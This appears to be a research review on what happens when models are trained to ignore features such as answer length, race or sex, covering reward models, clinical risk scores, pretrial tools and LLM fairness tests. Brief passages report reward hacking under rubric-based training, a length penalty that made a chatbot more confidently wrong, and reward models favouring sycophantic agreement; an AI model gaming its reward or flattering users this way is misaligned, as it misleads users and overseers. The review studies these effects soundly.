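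A gap in the list of qualities matters more in a variant that Srivastava and colleagues also tested. The language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one on the listed qualities, and the researchers label the two answers a tie. If the better answer had a drug warning and the rewrite doesn't, the reward model learns that the warning is irrelevant. Incomplete edits cause the same mistake in text classifiers. The variant did best on the altered answers, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

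Developers sometimes train chatbots on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each request, and omissions from these lists already cause problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong language models chose the trained version when judging by the rubric, but the original when judging overall quality without it. The study attributes this to qualities that rubrics leave out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

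Rubrics tend to reward answers for what they include. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer. A model can meet such criteria by writing more, and they don't penalise errors in the extra text. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes efforts to add missing criteria, for instance by comparing the current model's answers with a control model's during training. It proposes rewarding precision as well, since the list of criteria may remain incomplete.

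### Answer length

Length is the most thoroughly studied quality that developers try to make a reward model ignore. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. They compared ordinary training with two existing corrections. One balances the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, called Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Their own method keeps the length score but learns from each question how much weight to give it.

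| Training | Agreement with annotators | Correlation of score with length | Errors where annotators chose the shorter answer | Errors where they chose the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The ordinary reward model overvalued length. When annotators preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them less than half the time. Both corrections removed most of the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered agreement with annotators by 3 to 4 points.

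Bu and colleagues emphasise that the corrections more than doubled errors on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer. That is weak evidence that length was informative, because any method that stops favouring long answers will make more mistakes on those pairs. The fall in overall agreement with annotators is better evidence. The ordinary model's error rates imply that annotators chose the longer answer in roughly six pairs out of ten, so always picking it would have done about as well as either correction. But this doesn't show whether the annotators had good reasons for their choices or overvalued length themselves.

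Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content by having GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but added no information, lost more often than they won. Answers padded with loosely related details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Length therefore seems to help mainly when it adds information, at least with GPT-4 as the judge. People may value extra information less than GPT-4 does.

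Correcting a reward model's preference for length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer expanded to almost three times that length. An older reward model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, favoured shorter answers and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

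Fein and colleagues then corrected the scores by changing the network's activations. They took the difference between the average activations for long and short correct answers as a direction, and removed it. This reduced the bias in both kinds of reward model. In the older one, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the newer ones, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31, because the correction restored some of the credit for long answers. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

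Fein and colleagues couldn't use the same approach to reduce the reward for agreeing with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing the reward for agreeing with right ones or causing other harm. Chat models trained to ignore hints have a similar problem.

Newer methods of correcting for length model its effect more carefully. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use counterfactual pairs to separate content from verbosity. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead of a straight line to the relation between length and score. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), reward models trained with a stronger causal penalty ranked shorter answers higher, which is an improvement only if those answers are at least as good as the longer ones.

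Whether a correction has worked also depends on which answers are compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how score depends on length across many questions and subtracts that estimate from the score. In five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score across questions fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But in use, a reward model chooses between answers to the same question, and among those answers the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

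### What a length penalty did to a chatbot

*Reward Bias Substitution* also followed a length correction through to the model it trained. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with the reward

R − λ · (number of tokens)/100

where R is the reward model's score and a token is a word or part of a word. They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
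|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

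*Reward Bias Substitution* explains the result as a shift in bias from length to confidence. Shorter answers have less room for doubts, and reward models give confident answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with an expression of doubt. But the shorter answers may also have left out steps that helped the chatbot get the question right. The experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one training dataset, so the size of the effect may differ with others.

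A length penalty could also favour flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the chatbot gave in to users.

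### Marking parts of a scene as irrelevant to a robot

Robots can learn a reward from demonstrations, but a demonstration can be ambiguous. Someone who guides a robot's arm around a laptop may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to a person, or move in a curve. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to narrow down what the person wants. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which include the positions of its hand and the laptop. GPT-4o then marks which of these numbers matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

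The researchers then add random noise to each number that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, and penalise any change in the reward:

λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here r is the learned reward, s is the state, ℓ is the instruction, and mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 otherwise. s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with noise added to number j. Training also fits the reward to the demonstrations, so if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the demonstrations can still show that it matters.

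In simulation, the reward trained with the penalty picked the better of two movements up to 15% more often than one that received the instruction but no penalty. The method without the penalty needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero. This beat the method without masks when the masks were perfect, but did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. They suggest that zeroing the numbers deleted information the reward needed, which more demonstrations couldn't restore.

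The quality of the masks depended on the instruction. Hwang and colleagues tested clear instructions, vague ones such as "Stay away", and vague ones that GPT-5 had clarified by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered and were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

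With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked some irrelevant numbers as relevant but never missed a relevant one. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many unnecessary marks but didn't reduce the number of relevant features that GPT-4o missed. This test used six simple preferences, each about one object. The main simulation combined up to five considerations, such as the mug's angle and its distance from the person's face, so there were more relevant features to miss.

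The researchers tested the penalty on a real robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. They measured how far the movement selected using the learned reward fell short of the best one available. Compared with the method without masks, the penalty reduced this shortfall by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o.

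## What happens when race or sex is declared irrelevant?

People who declare race or sex irrelevant often mean that it should not affect decisions, so measuring a model's accuracy can't settle whether they are right. Measurements can show whether ignoring the feature changes the model's errors, and for whom. Two hospitals that agree on those facts could still reasonably make different choices about whether to use the feature.

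### Predicting cancer with and without race

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, doctors must decide how closely to watch for the cancer's return. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that predicts recurrence should use race and ethnicity. Their data covered 4,230 patients who had surgery in southern California between 2008 and 2013. Within three years the cancer returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

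One model used features such as age and tumour stage, and another added race and ethnicity. Each flagged patients whose predicted risk of recurrence was above 5%. The researchers chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. In the table, "missed" is the share of patients with a recurrence whom the model didn't flag, and "false alarms" is the share of patients without one whom it did flag.

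| Group | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Everyone | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Adding race hardly changed the total share of missed recurrences, but it changed whose recurrences the model missed. Without race, the model gives patients with the same clinical features the same risk, which is too high for many White patients and too low for many others. It therefore flags more White patients than it would with race included, and catches nearly all their recurrences. Some of the changes involve very few people. Only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall in the share missed, from 10.0%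 to 1.6%, represents roughly five patients.

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out of the model may harm minority patients, but their results for Black patients are mixed. Including race brought the predicted risks closer to the actual rates, but it made the model slightly worse at ranking Black patients by risk (the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76). Net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary tests, also fell for Black and White patients and rose for the other two groups. Separate models for each group ranked patients worse overall, probably because each was trained on fewer examples.

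*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports a similar trade-off. When the model included race, it identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

### When race changes what another feature means

A model may also need race to interpret the features it keeps. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. None had previously had the disease, and 69% were Black. A standard predictor is whether a close relative has had it, but patients don't always know, and doctors don't always ask.

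Black participants were less likely than White participants to report an affected relative (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% vs. 4.4%), although a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it had almost no predictive value.

A model that ignores race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and in this study family history multiplied the odds by 1.26. When Zink and colleagues let the weight vary by race, the multiplier was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. They explain that a record with no family history is less reassuring for a Black patient, because it may only mean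 that the patient didn't know or the doctor didn't ask.

But missing reports alone could hardly produce so large a difference. If a tenth of Black participants had an affected relative and only 5.9% reported it, those who didn't report it would make up about 4% of the Black participants without a reported history. That would lower an odds ratio of 1.74 only to about 1.69. Mistaken reports, or other differences between the groups, must account for much of the rest. Zink and colleagues accept that other effects may contribute, and their result remained when they coded family history differently and added income, education and insurance. Whatever the cause, the model could account for the difference only by using race.

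Black participants made up 66.1% of the high-risk group (the half with the highest predicted risk) when the model ignored race, and 74.4% when it used race. Including race raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, so an overseer who looked only at the AUC would have seen little reason to keep it in the model.

*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* found a similar pattern when predicting advanced growths in the bowel. In a model for all patients, race added almost nothing. But when the researchers built a separate model for each group, their selection procedure kept family history for European Americans and dropped it for African Americans. Such procedures can drop a useful feature by chance, so this is only modest support. Still, it shows how testing race by itself could miss its effect on how well another feature predicts risk.

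### How much do decisions improve?

Better predictions help patients only if they change what doctors do. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes in about 18,000 American adults from age and body mass index, without using race. Among Asian Americans whom the model gave a 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes. Adding family history, waist size, income and several other features didn't remove such errors. Guidelines suggest screening people whose risk is above roughly 1.5%, so the model would wrongly advise some Asian Americans against a test.

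The loss from such a mistake is small, though. The average gain from screening someone is

rB − C

where r is the person's risk, B is the benefit of finding a case and C is the cost of the test. If a test costs $100 and finding a case is worth $7,000, screening pays when the risk exceeds 1.4%. For someone with a risk of 2% the gain is $40. People far from the threshold get the same advice with or without race, and people near it have little to gain or lose. Using race was worth an average of $1.50 per person, and about $7.70 per Asian American.

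*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to three other diseases. The unit of net benefit in the table is one correct intervention, such as giving a statin to a person who would otherwise develop heart disease.

| Disease | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people, without race | Added by using race |
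|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

These figures may overstate the value of race, because the researchers assumed the models with race gave the correct risks. They also averaged those risks over racial groups to make the models without race, whereas a developer could train a new model on other features that partly replace race.

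But the gains are small only if doctors treat everyone who would benefit. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, the cut-off for heart disease risk would rise from 7.5% to 12%, and many people just below it would lose a treatment that would help them. Using race would then add about 80 units to a net benefit of 533 per 10,000 Black patients. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the treatment is scarce, as well as what the model predicts, to judge how much race matters.

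### The case for leaving race out

The best-known argument for removing race comes from kidney medicine. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the standard formula raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. A higher result means healthier kidneys. If a patient needed a value below 20 to qualify for a transplant, the correction would turn an 18 into a 21 and rule the patient out. The correction delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

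Removing race from the formula also makes it less accurate. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which the formula without race underestimated kidney function more for Black people than for White people. But even a correction that is right on average applies the same 16% to a muscular patient and a frail one. Race is a poor proxy for something doctors can measure directly, and a better measurement may make race unnecessary, as the network that predicted pain from knee X-rays partly did.

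*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common arguments against using race in medical predictions: that race is a social category and not a biological one, that nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness, that using it may worsen health inequities, and that its use offends many people. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) replies to the causal argument by saying that a doctor can predict a risk without knowing its cause. The same reply works for the argument about social categories, since a social category can correlate with poverty or poor access to care. Manski adds that race might stop being useful for prediction if doctors knew enough about patients' DNA and surroundings.

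Whether using race worsens inequities is a factual question, and the answer differs from case to case. The kidney correction kept some Black patients from care, while the adjustment that Zink and colleagues tested would refer more Black patients for screening.

Error rates can't refute the objection that race-based prediction is offensive. Manski suggests that patients who dislike the practice might accept it for a large enough benefit to their health. By that standard, the small gains Coots and colleagues found are an argument for leaving race out of many ordinary screening decisions, particularly if using it would make patients trust doctors less, though this argument is much weaker when treatment is rationed.

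### Sex and the risk of reoffending

US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed in 2018 that women reoffend less often than men with the same score on COMPAS, a widely used tool. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reproduces their chart.

A score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical criminal records, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend. The most accurate score that ignores sex is 46% for all of them, which is 16 points too high for the women and 4 points too low for the men. A judge who detains everyone who scores above 40% would detain all the women, although their risk is only 30%.

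The exact rates for COMPAS should be read with caution, because the dataset compiled by the news organisation ProPublica contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that correcting the data raised the average score at which reoffenders start to outnumber other defendants from about 5.3 to 6.9 out of 10.

*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes the same problem in another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, whose score for new violent crime is harsher on women. The paper argues that including race or sex would make its predictions more precise, and cites an analysis of Kentucky data in which race added predictive value. It also notes that politicians are reluctant to accept distinctions based on race or sex.

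That reluctance is easier to defend here than in medicine. A higher estimate of cancer risk usually leads to an extra test, but a higher estimate of reoffending may lead to jail. If the score included sex, a man could be detained when a woman with the same record went free. Someone can accept that including sex would reduce errors and still think the state shouldn't do it.

### Questions on which groups differ

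People ask language models questions about both facts and values. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues point out that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded treating every group alike. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer names one of two groups in half of each set and treats the groups the same in the other half.

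Four sets are about facts. One covers which religious groups a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director. American law generally forbids religious discrimination in hiring but allows an exception here. The answers in the other four depend on values. These sets cover which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, whether a profession should make an effort to recruit more Black or White Americans, and who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

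The researchers scored the models in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on the questions where the groups differ. Contextual awareness is

A / (A + W)

where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both alike. A model with 600 correct answers out of 1,000 and 200 unwarranted distinctions would score 60% and 75%. Random guessing gives a third on both.

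Of ten models from 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 95%, but they seldom exceeded 75% on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added instructions that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on questions about values but also on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't as well.

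These were changes to the prompt, so they don't show that training had made the models ignore group differences. Instruction tuning improved both scores in the five models that the researchers could compare before and after it. On the questions about values, a "wrong" answer means only that the model's answer conflicts with the values behind the test. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of those answers differently, and Wang and colleagues say that users should choose the question sets whose values they share.

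### Newer models

The problem persists in models from 2026. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on all eight sets with 22 combinations of prompts. The table shows its lowest and highest scores.

| Questions | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 20–30% | 22–37% |
| Groups in occupations | 85–90% | 52–56% |
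| Law | 75–79% | 77–89% |
| Asylum | 46–68% | 54–78% |
| Harmful assumptions | 14–40% | 96–99% |
| Harmful phrases | 26–55% | 86–93% |
| Affirmative action | 70–88% | 74–86% |
| Cultural appropriation | 47–61% | 95–99% |

On the harmful assumptions set, GPT-5.5 rarely singled out a group without good reason, but it missed most of the cases where the test required a distinction. On the occupations set, it did the reverse. The model therefore isn't consistently biased towards equal treatment. Its score on a single set could also change by up to 30 points depending on the prompt.

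*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the four sets about values. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 77% of the differences on affirmative action, but the average fell to 25% after follow-up messages. Two of the three messages asked it to avoid bias, and the third only repeated the question, so part of the fall may come from asking twice. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, which isn't how people normally use them.

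Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models could recognise relevant differences but defaulted to equal treatment as a simple rule, so they asked each model to decide whether group membership mattered before it answered. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but often because the model now judged group membership relevant even when it wasn't. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that the group mattered in 97% of questions, when the correct figure was half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers supplied the correct decision instead, accuracy rose to 86%. That decision gives away much of the answer, but the gap still suggests that the model mainly struggled to judge relevance.

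### Training a model to ignore race and sex

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) imposed the constraint in training. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. A language model following a written policy labelled 67% of the pairs as ones where the two people should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions. It labelled 15% as ones where the answers should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers, and 18% as ones where either approach was acceptable.

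Ordinary training with a reward model made a small language model more helpful but made it treat people less equally by race and sex. This was partly because the reward model usually scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. It also gave higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt.

The researchers' best method compares the answers to both prompts as if they had been written for the same person. It adds a penalty of

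½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the model's answers to them, r is the reward and E is an average over many answers. The function τ swaps words such as "she" and "he", so the answers can still differ in those words without penalty. The penalty applied only to pairs labelled as needing the same answer.

Three language models acting as judges found that the penalty reduced unwarranted differences in advice and tone, but didn't restore the level of equality the model had before reward training. When the researchers also trained on the other pairs, without the penalty, the model kept the quality of its answers where race or sex mattered, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it. The penalty therefore didn't affect other cases, though a similar penalty in the toxicity classifiers did.

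The result depends on the labels, which Demir and colleagues acknowledge are contestable. Under their policy, positively framed requests should get the same answer unless there is a specific reason for a difference. The policy allows either tailored or neutral advice before a blind date, but another overseer could decide that a man and a woman should get the same advice, or that a woman needs different advice about safety.

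## How can one detect that a discarded feature mattered?

Developers who train a model to ignore a feature usually check whether the model ignores it, whether average accuracy has held up, and whether the answers match human labels. A model can do well on all three checks and still have a serious blind spot.

### Why the usual checks miss the mistake

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests alter something that shouldn't matter and count any change in the output as a failure. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of the tweets. Such tests find real faults, and in a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. But like the stress tests that Veitch and colleagues describe,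 they can't show that the feature should have mattered, and a program that called every tweet neutral would pass all of them.

The mistake is hard to detect from average accuracy when the discarded feature matters in few cases. In the earlier example, the feature mattered in one case in a hundred, and ignoring it lowered average accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Human labels also fail as a check if the labellers share the overseer's mistaken belief, because their labels will then repeat the constrained model's errors. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) observe in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that in most datasets labelled by people, the label depends only on features that the labellers treat as relevant. For example, someone who labels coloured digits looks at the shape and disregards the colour. Ahuja and colleagues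 note that in rare cases, such as when the object in a picture is blurred, labellers may use the background instead.

Measured outcomes, such as survival or the pain a patient reports, don't depend on what a labeller considered relevant. They are imperfect, since treatment changes who survives and arrest records partly reflect where police patrol. Still, an overseer looking for mistaken judgments about relevance should use a measured outcome wherever one exists.

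### Does the feature predict the label?

Before training, an overseer can check how well the feature alone predicts the label. For a recorded feature such as age, this takes one simple model. Orientation is harder, because usually nobody has written down which way up each object is. Lawrence and colleagues devised two tests for this situation. One needs no labels and measures how strongly a dataset favours particular orientations:

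1. Split the data at random into two halves, and rotate every object in one half by a random amount.
2. Train a small network to tell the rotated objects from the untouched ones.
3. Measure its accuracy on objects it hasn't seen.

If every orientation is equally common in the original pictures, the network can only guess which pictures have been randomly rotated, and it scores 50%. Its accuracy can approach 100% if all the objects stand the same way up. The maximum is lower when there are only a few possible rotations. One of the four quarter turns leaves a picture unchanged, so even a perfect network could score only 87.5% on handwritten digits, and the trained network scored 86.9%.

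A high score means that random rotation destroys information, but that information may have nothing to do with the label. The other test checks whether it does:

1. Use a small, untrained network to assign each object an orientation that turns when the object turns.
2. Train another network to predict the label from that orientation alone.
3. Repeat both steps with randomly rotated objects, whose orientation can't say anything about the label.
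4. Divide the error on the rotated objects by the error on the original ones. If the score is an accuracy, divide the other way round.

A ratio of 1 means that orientation alone doesn't help predict the label. The table compares both results with the effect of training an ordinary model on rotated copies and testing it on the original objects.

| Dataset and label | Accuracy at spotting rotated objects | Ratio for predicting the label | Effect of training on rotated copies |
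|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, category of object | 93.9% | 1.41 | Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 62.0% |
| QM7b, dipole moment of a molecule | 89.7% | 1.03 | Error fell by 48% |
| QM9, size of the dipole moment | 98.3% | 1.02 | Error fell by 11% |

All three datasets strongly favour some orientations, but orientation carried much information about the label only in ModelNet40, which was also the only dataset where training on rotations did harm. Lawrence and colleagues also made an artificial version of QM7b by turning each molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along a fixed axis. The ratio rose to about 3.5, and a network that could use orientation beat one with rotational symmetry built in.

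The label-free test can also uncover conventions that nobody intended as information. Some researchers train language models on crystals written as lists of atoms. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but Gruver and colleagues found that shuffling it made the models worse at generating crystals. Lawrence and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell shuffled lists from originals. It was right 95% of the time, so the lists followed an order that a model could learn.

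The tests don't explain why rotation helped so much with molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that small parts of a molecule appear in many orientations even when whole molecules don't. When they cut QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods, accuracy at spotting rotated examples fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. Training on rotations may therefore have taught the model something true about the parts.

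The ratio has several weaknesses. It worked poorly on handwritten digits, perhaps because four orientations can't distinguish ten digits. With continuous rotations, an orientation may be nearly unique to one object, so a powerful network could use it to memorise labels. The result also depends on how the untrained network assigns orientations, and nobody has established how high the ratio must be before augmentation does harm. On ModelNet40, the test took about 8.5 hours and training one of the shape classifiers took about 2.5, so it may be quicker to train the classifier with and without rotations.

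More generally, any check of a feature by itself is limited because a feature's usefulness can depend on the other features. Allergy helps predict lung cancer only when one knows that the patient coughs, so such a check would miss it. Yellow fingers would pass, although they add nothing to a model that already has smoking as an input.

### Does the feature predict the errors?

Once the model is trained, the overseer can check whether the model's mistakes depend on the discarded feature. This requires a record of the feature, even though the model never sees it.

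Take an invented case in which a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of some complication, and 200 of them have it. The model looks perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the actual rates. Now split the patients by a feature that the overseer judged irrelevant. Of the 500 without it, 80 had the complication, and of the 500 with it, 120 did. The rates are 16% and 24%, a gap of 8 points. If the feature made no difference, the standard error of the gap (roughly the size of a typical chance gap) would be

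√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. The observed gap is about 3.2 times as large, and chance would produce one at least that big only about once in 600 tries.

The usual measures barely change when the model ignores the feature. Accuracy is 80% either way, because "no complication" is the best guess for every patient. The average log loss is 0.722 bits without the feature and 0.715 bits when the model uses the two correct rates. The difference, about 0.007 bits, is the conditional mutual information in this sample. But as with the coughing patients, the feature could still change who gets treated, for instance if doctors gave a preventive drug to everyone whose risk was above 22%.

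Real models predict different risks for different patients, so the overseer can add up the predicted risks in each group and compare the total with the number of complications that occurred in that group.

This check can miss a feature that matters if there is too little data. With 200 patients and the same two rates, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A 2-point gap would need 16,000 patients to stand out as clearly as the 8-point gap does with 1,000. An overseer who tests many features will also find gaps that are due to chance. Among 600 features that make no difference, about one will show a gap as large as the one in the example, so a surprising result needs to be confirmed on new data.

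Effects can also cancel out. Suppose the feature raises the risk from 16% to 24% for men and lowers it from 24% to 16% for women. If there are equal numbers of men and women both among people with the feature and among people without it, the overall risk will be 20% in both groups. A feature may also predict errors only because the model uses its other inputs badly. If a model gives smoking too little weight, yellow fingers will predict its mistakes. To address both problems, the overseer can train one small model to predict the errors from the kept features and another to predict them from the kept features plus the discarded one. If the second does better on new cases, the discarded feature adds something that the kept features don't supply, or at least something the small model couldn't extract from them.

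### Training a matched model without the constraint

A more direct check is to train another model with the same data, design and settings but without the constraint, and compare the two. The overseer needs to train each model several times, because networks trained from different random starting points also differ.

Wang and colleagues showed that a constraint can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, so the comparison should be made separately for each class, group and domain. Overall figures can hide these differences, as they did in the lipstick experiment.

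Small groups make such comparisons noisy. If two models are each about 80% accurate on separate samples of 100 people, their scores could easily differ by 10 points by chance. The overseer can get a clearer comparison by testing both models on the same 100 people and looking only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 12 people, and the unconstrained model is right about 11 of them. That is also a 10-point difference, but if the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 160 tries.

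It also helps to read the examples on which the two models disagree. In the toxicity experiment by Garg and colleagues, counting the missed comments couldn't have distinguished those whose toxicity depended on which group they named from those the ordinary classifier may have caught for bad reasons.

The size of the difference may depend on the design of the network. When Lawrence and colleagues repeated the ModelNet40 experiment with a different network, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 76.8%, a loss of about 8 points instead of 16. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but an overseer who had run only one would have had a poor idea of the size of the loss.

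Even a careful comparison of the constrained and unconstrained models can miss a feature that mattered. Developers often start from a pretrained model, and if its original training already removed the feature, both versions will lack it. If the labels come from people who ignored the feature, both models will learn to ignore it too. The unconstrained model may also have had too few examples to learn what the feature means in rare cases. The comparison can also make a feature seem to matter when it didn't, because the constrained model may do worse if someone removed the feature clumsily and damaged its surroundings, as with the barbell in the sports photographs.

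### Pairs that should match and pairs that should differ

An invariance test uses only pairs of inputs that should get the same answer. Adding pairs that should get different answers can reveal a model that ignores too much.

CheckList includes tests of both kinds. In one task, a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues changed a person's name either in both questions, which shouldn't affect the answer, or in only one, which makes the questions different. BERT failed 11.8% of the time when the name changed in both and 35.1% of the time when it changed in one. RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1% of the time. A model that ignored names would have done perfectly when the name changed in both questions and failed when it changed in one. Someone who ran only the invariance test would have ranked it above both real models.

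Sometimes a tester doesn't know the exact answer but knows which direction the model's output should move when the input changes. For example, adding an insult to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment rating more positive, but Google's sentiment service rated tweets noticeably more positive after such additions 34.6% of the time. These directional tests need no labels, so they are almost as easy to run as invariance tests.

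The tester should report results for matching and differing pairs separately. A model that never responds to the feature gets every matching pair right and every differing pair wrong. A model that always responds can do the reverse, so both can score 50% if the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair. Evaluations that give chat models only wrong hints have the same gap as an invariance test.

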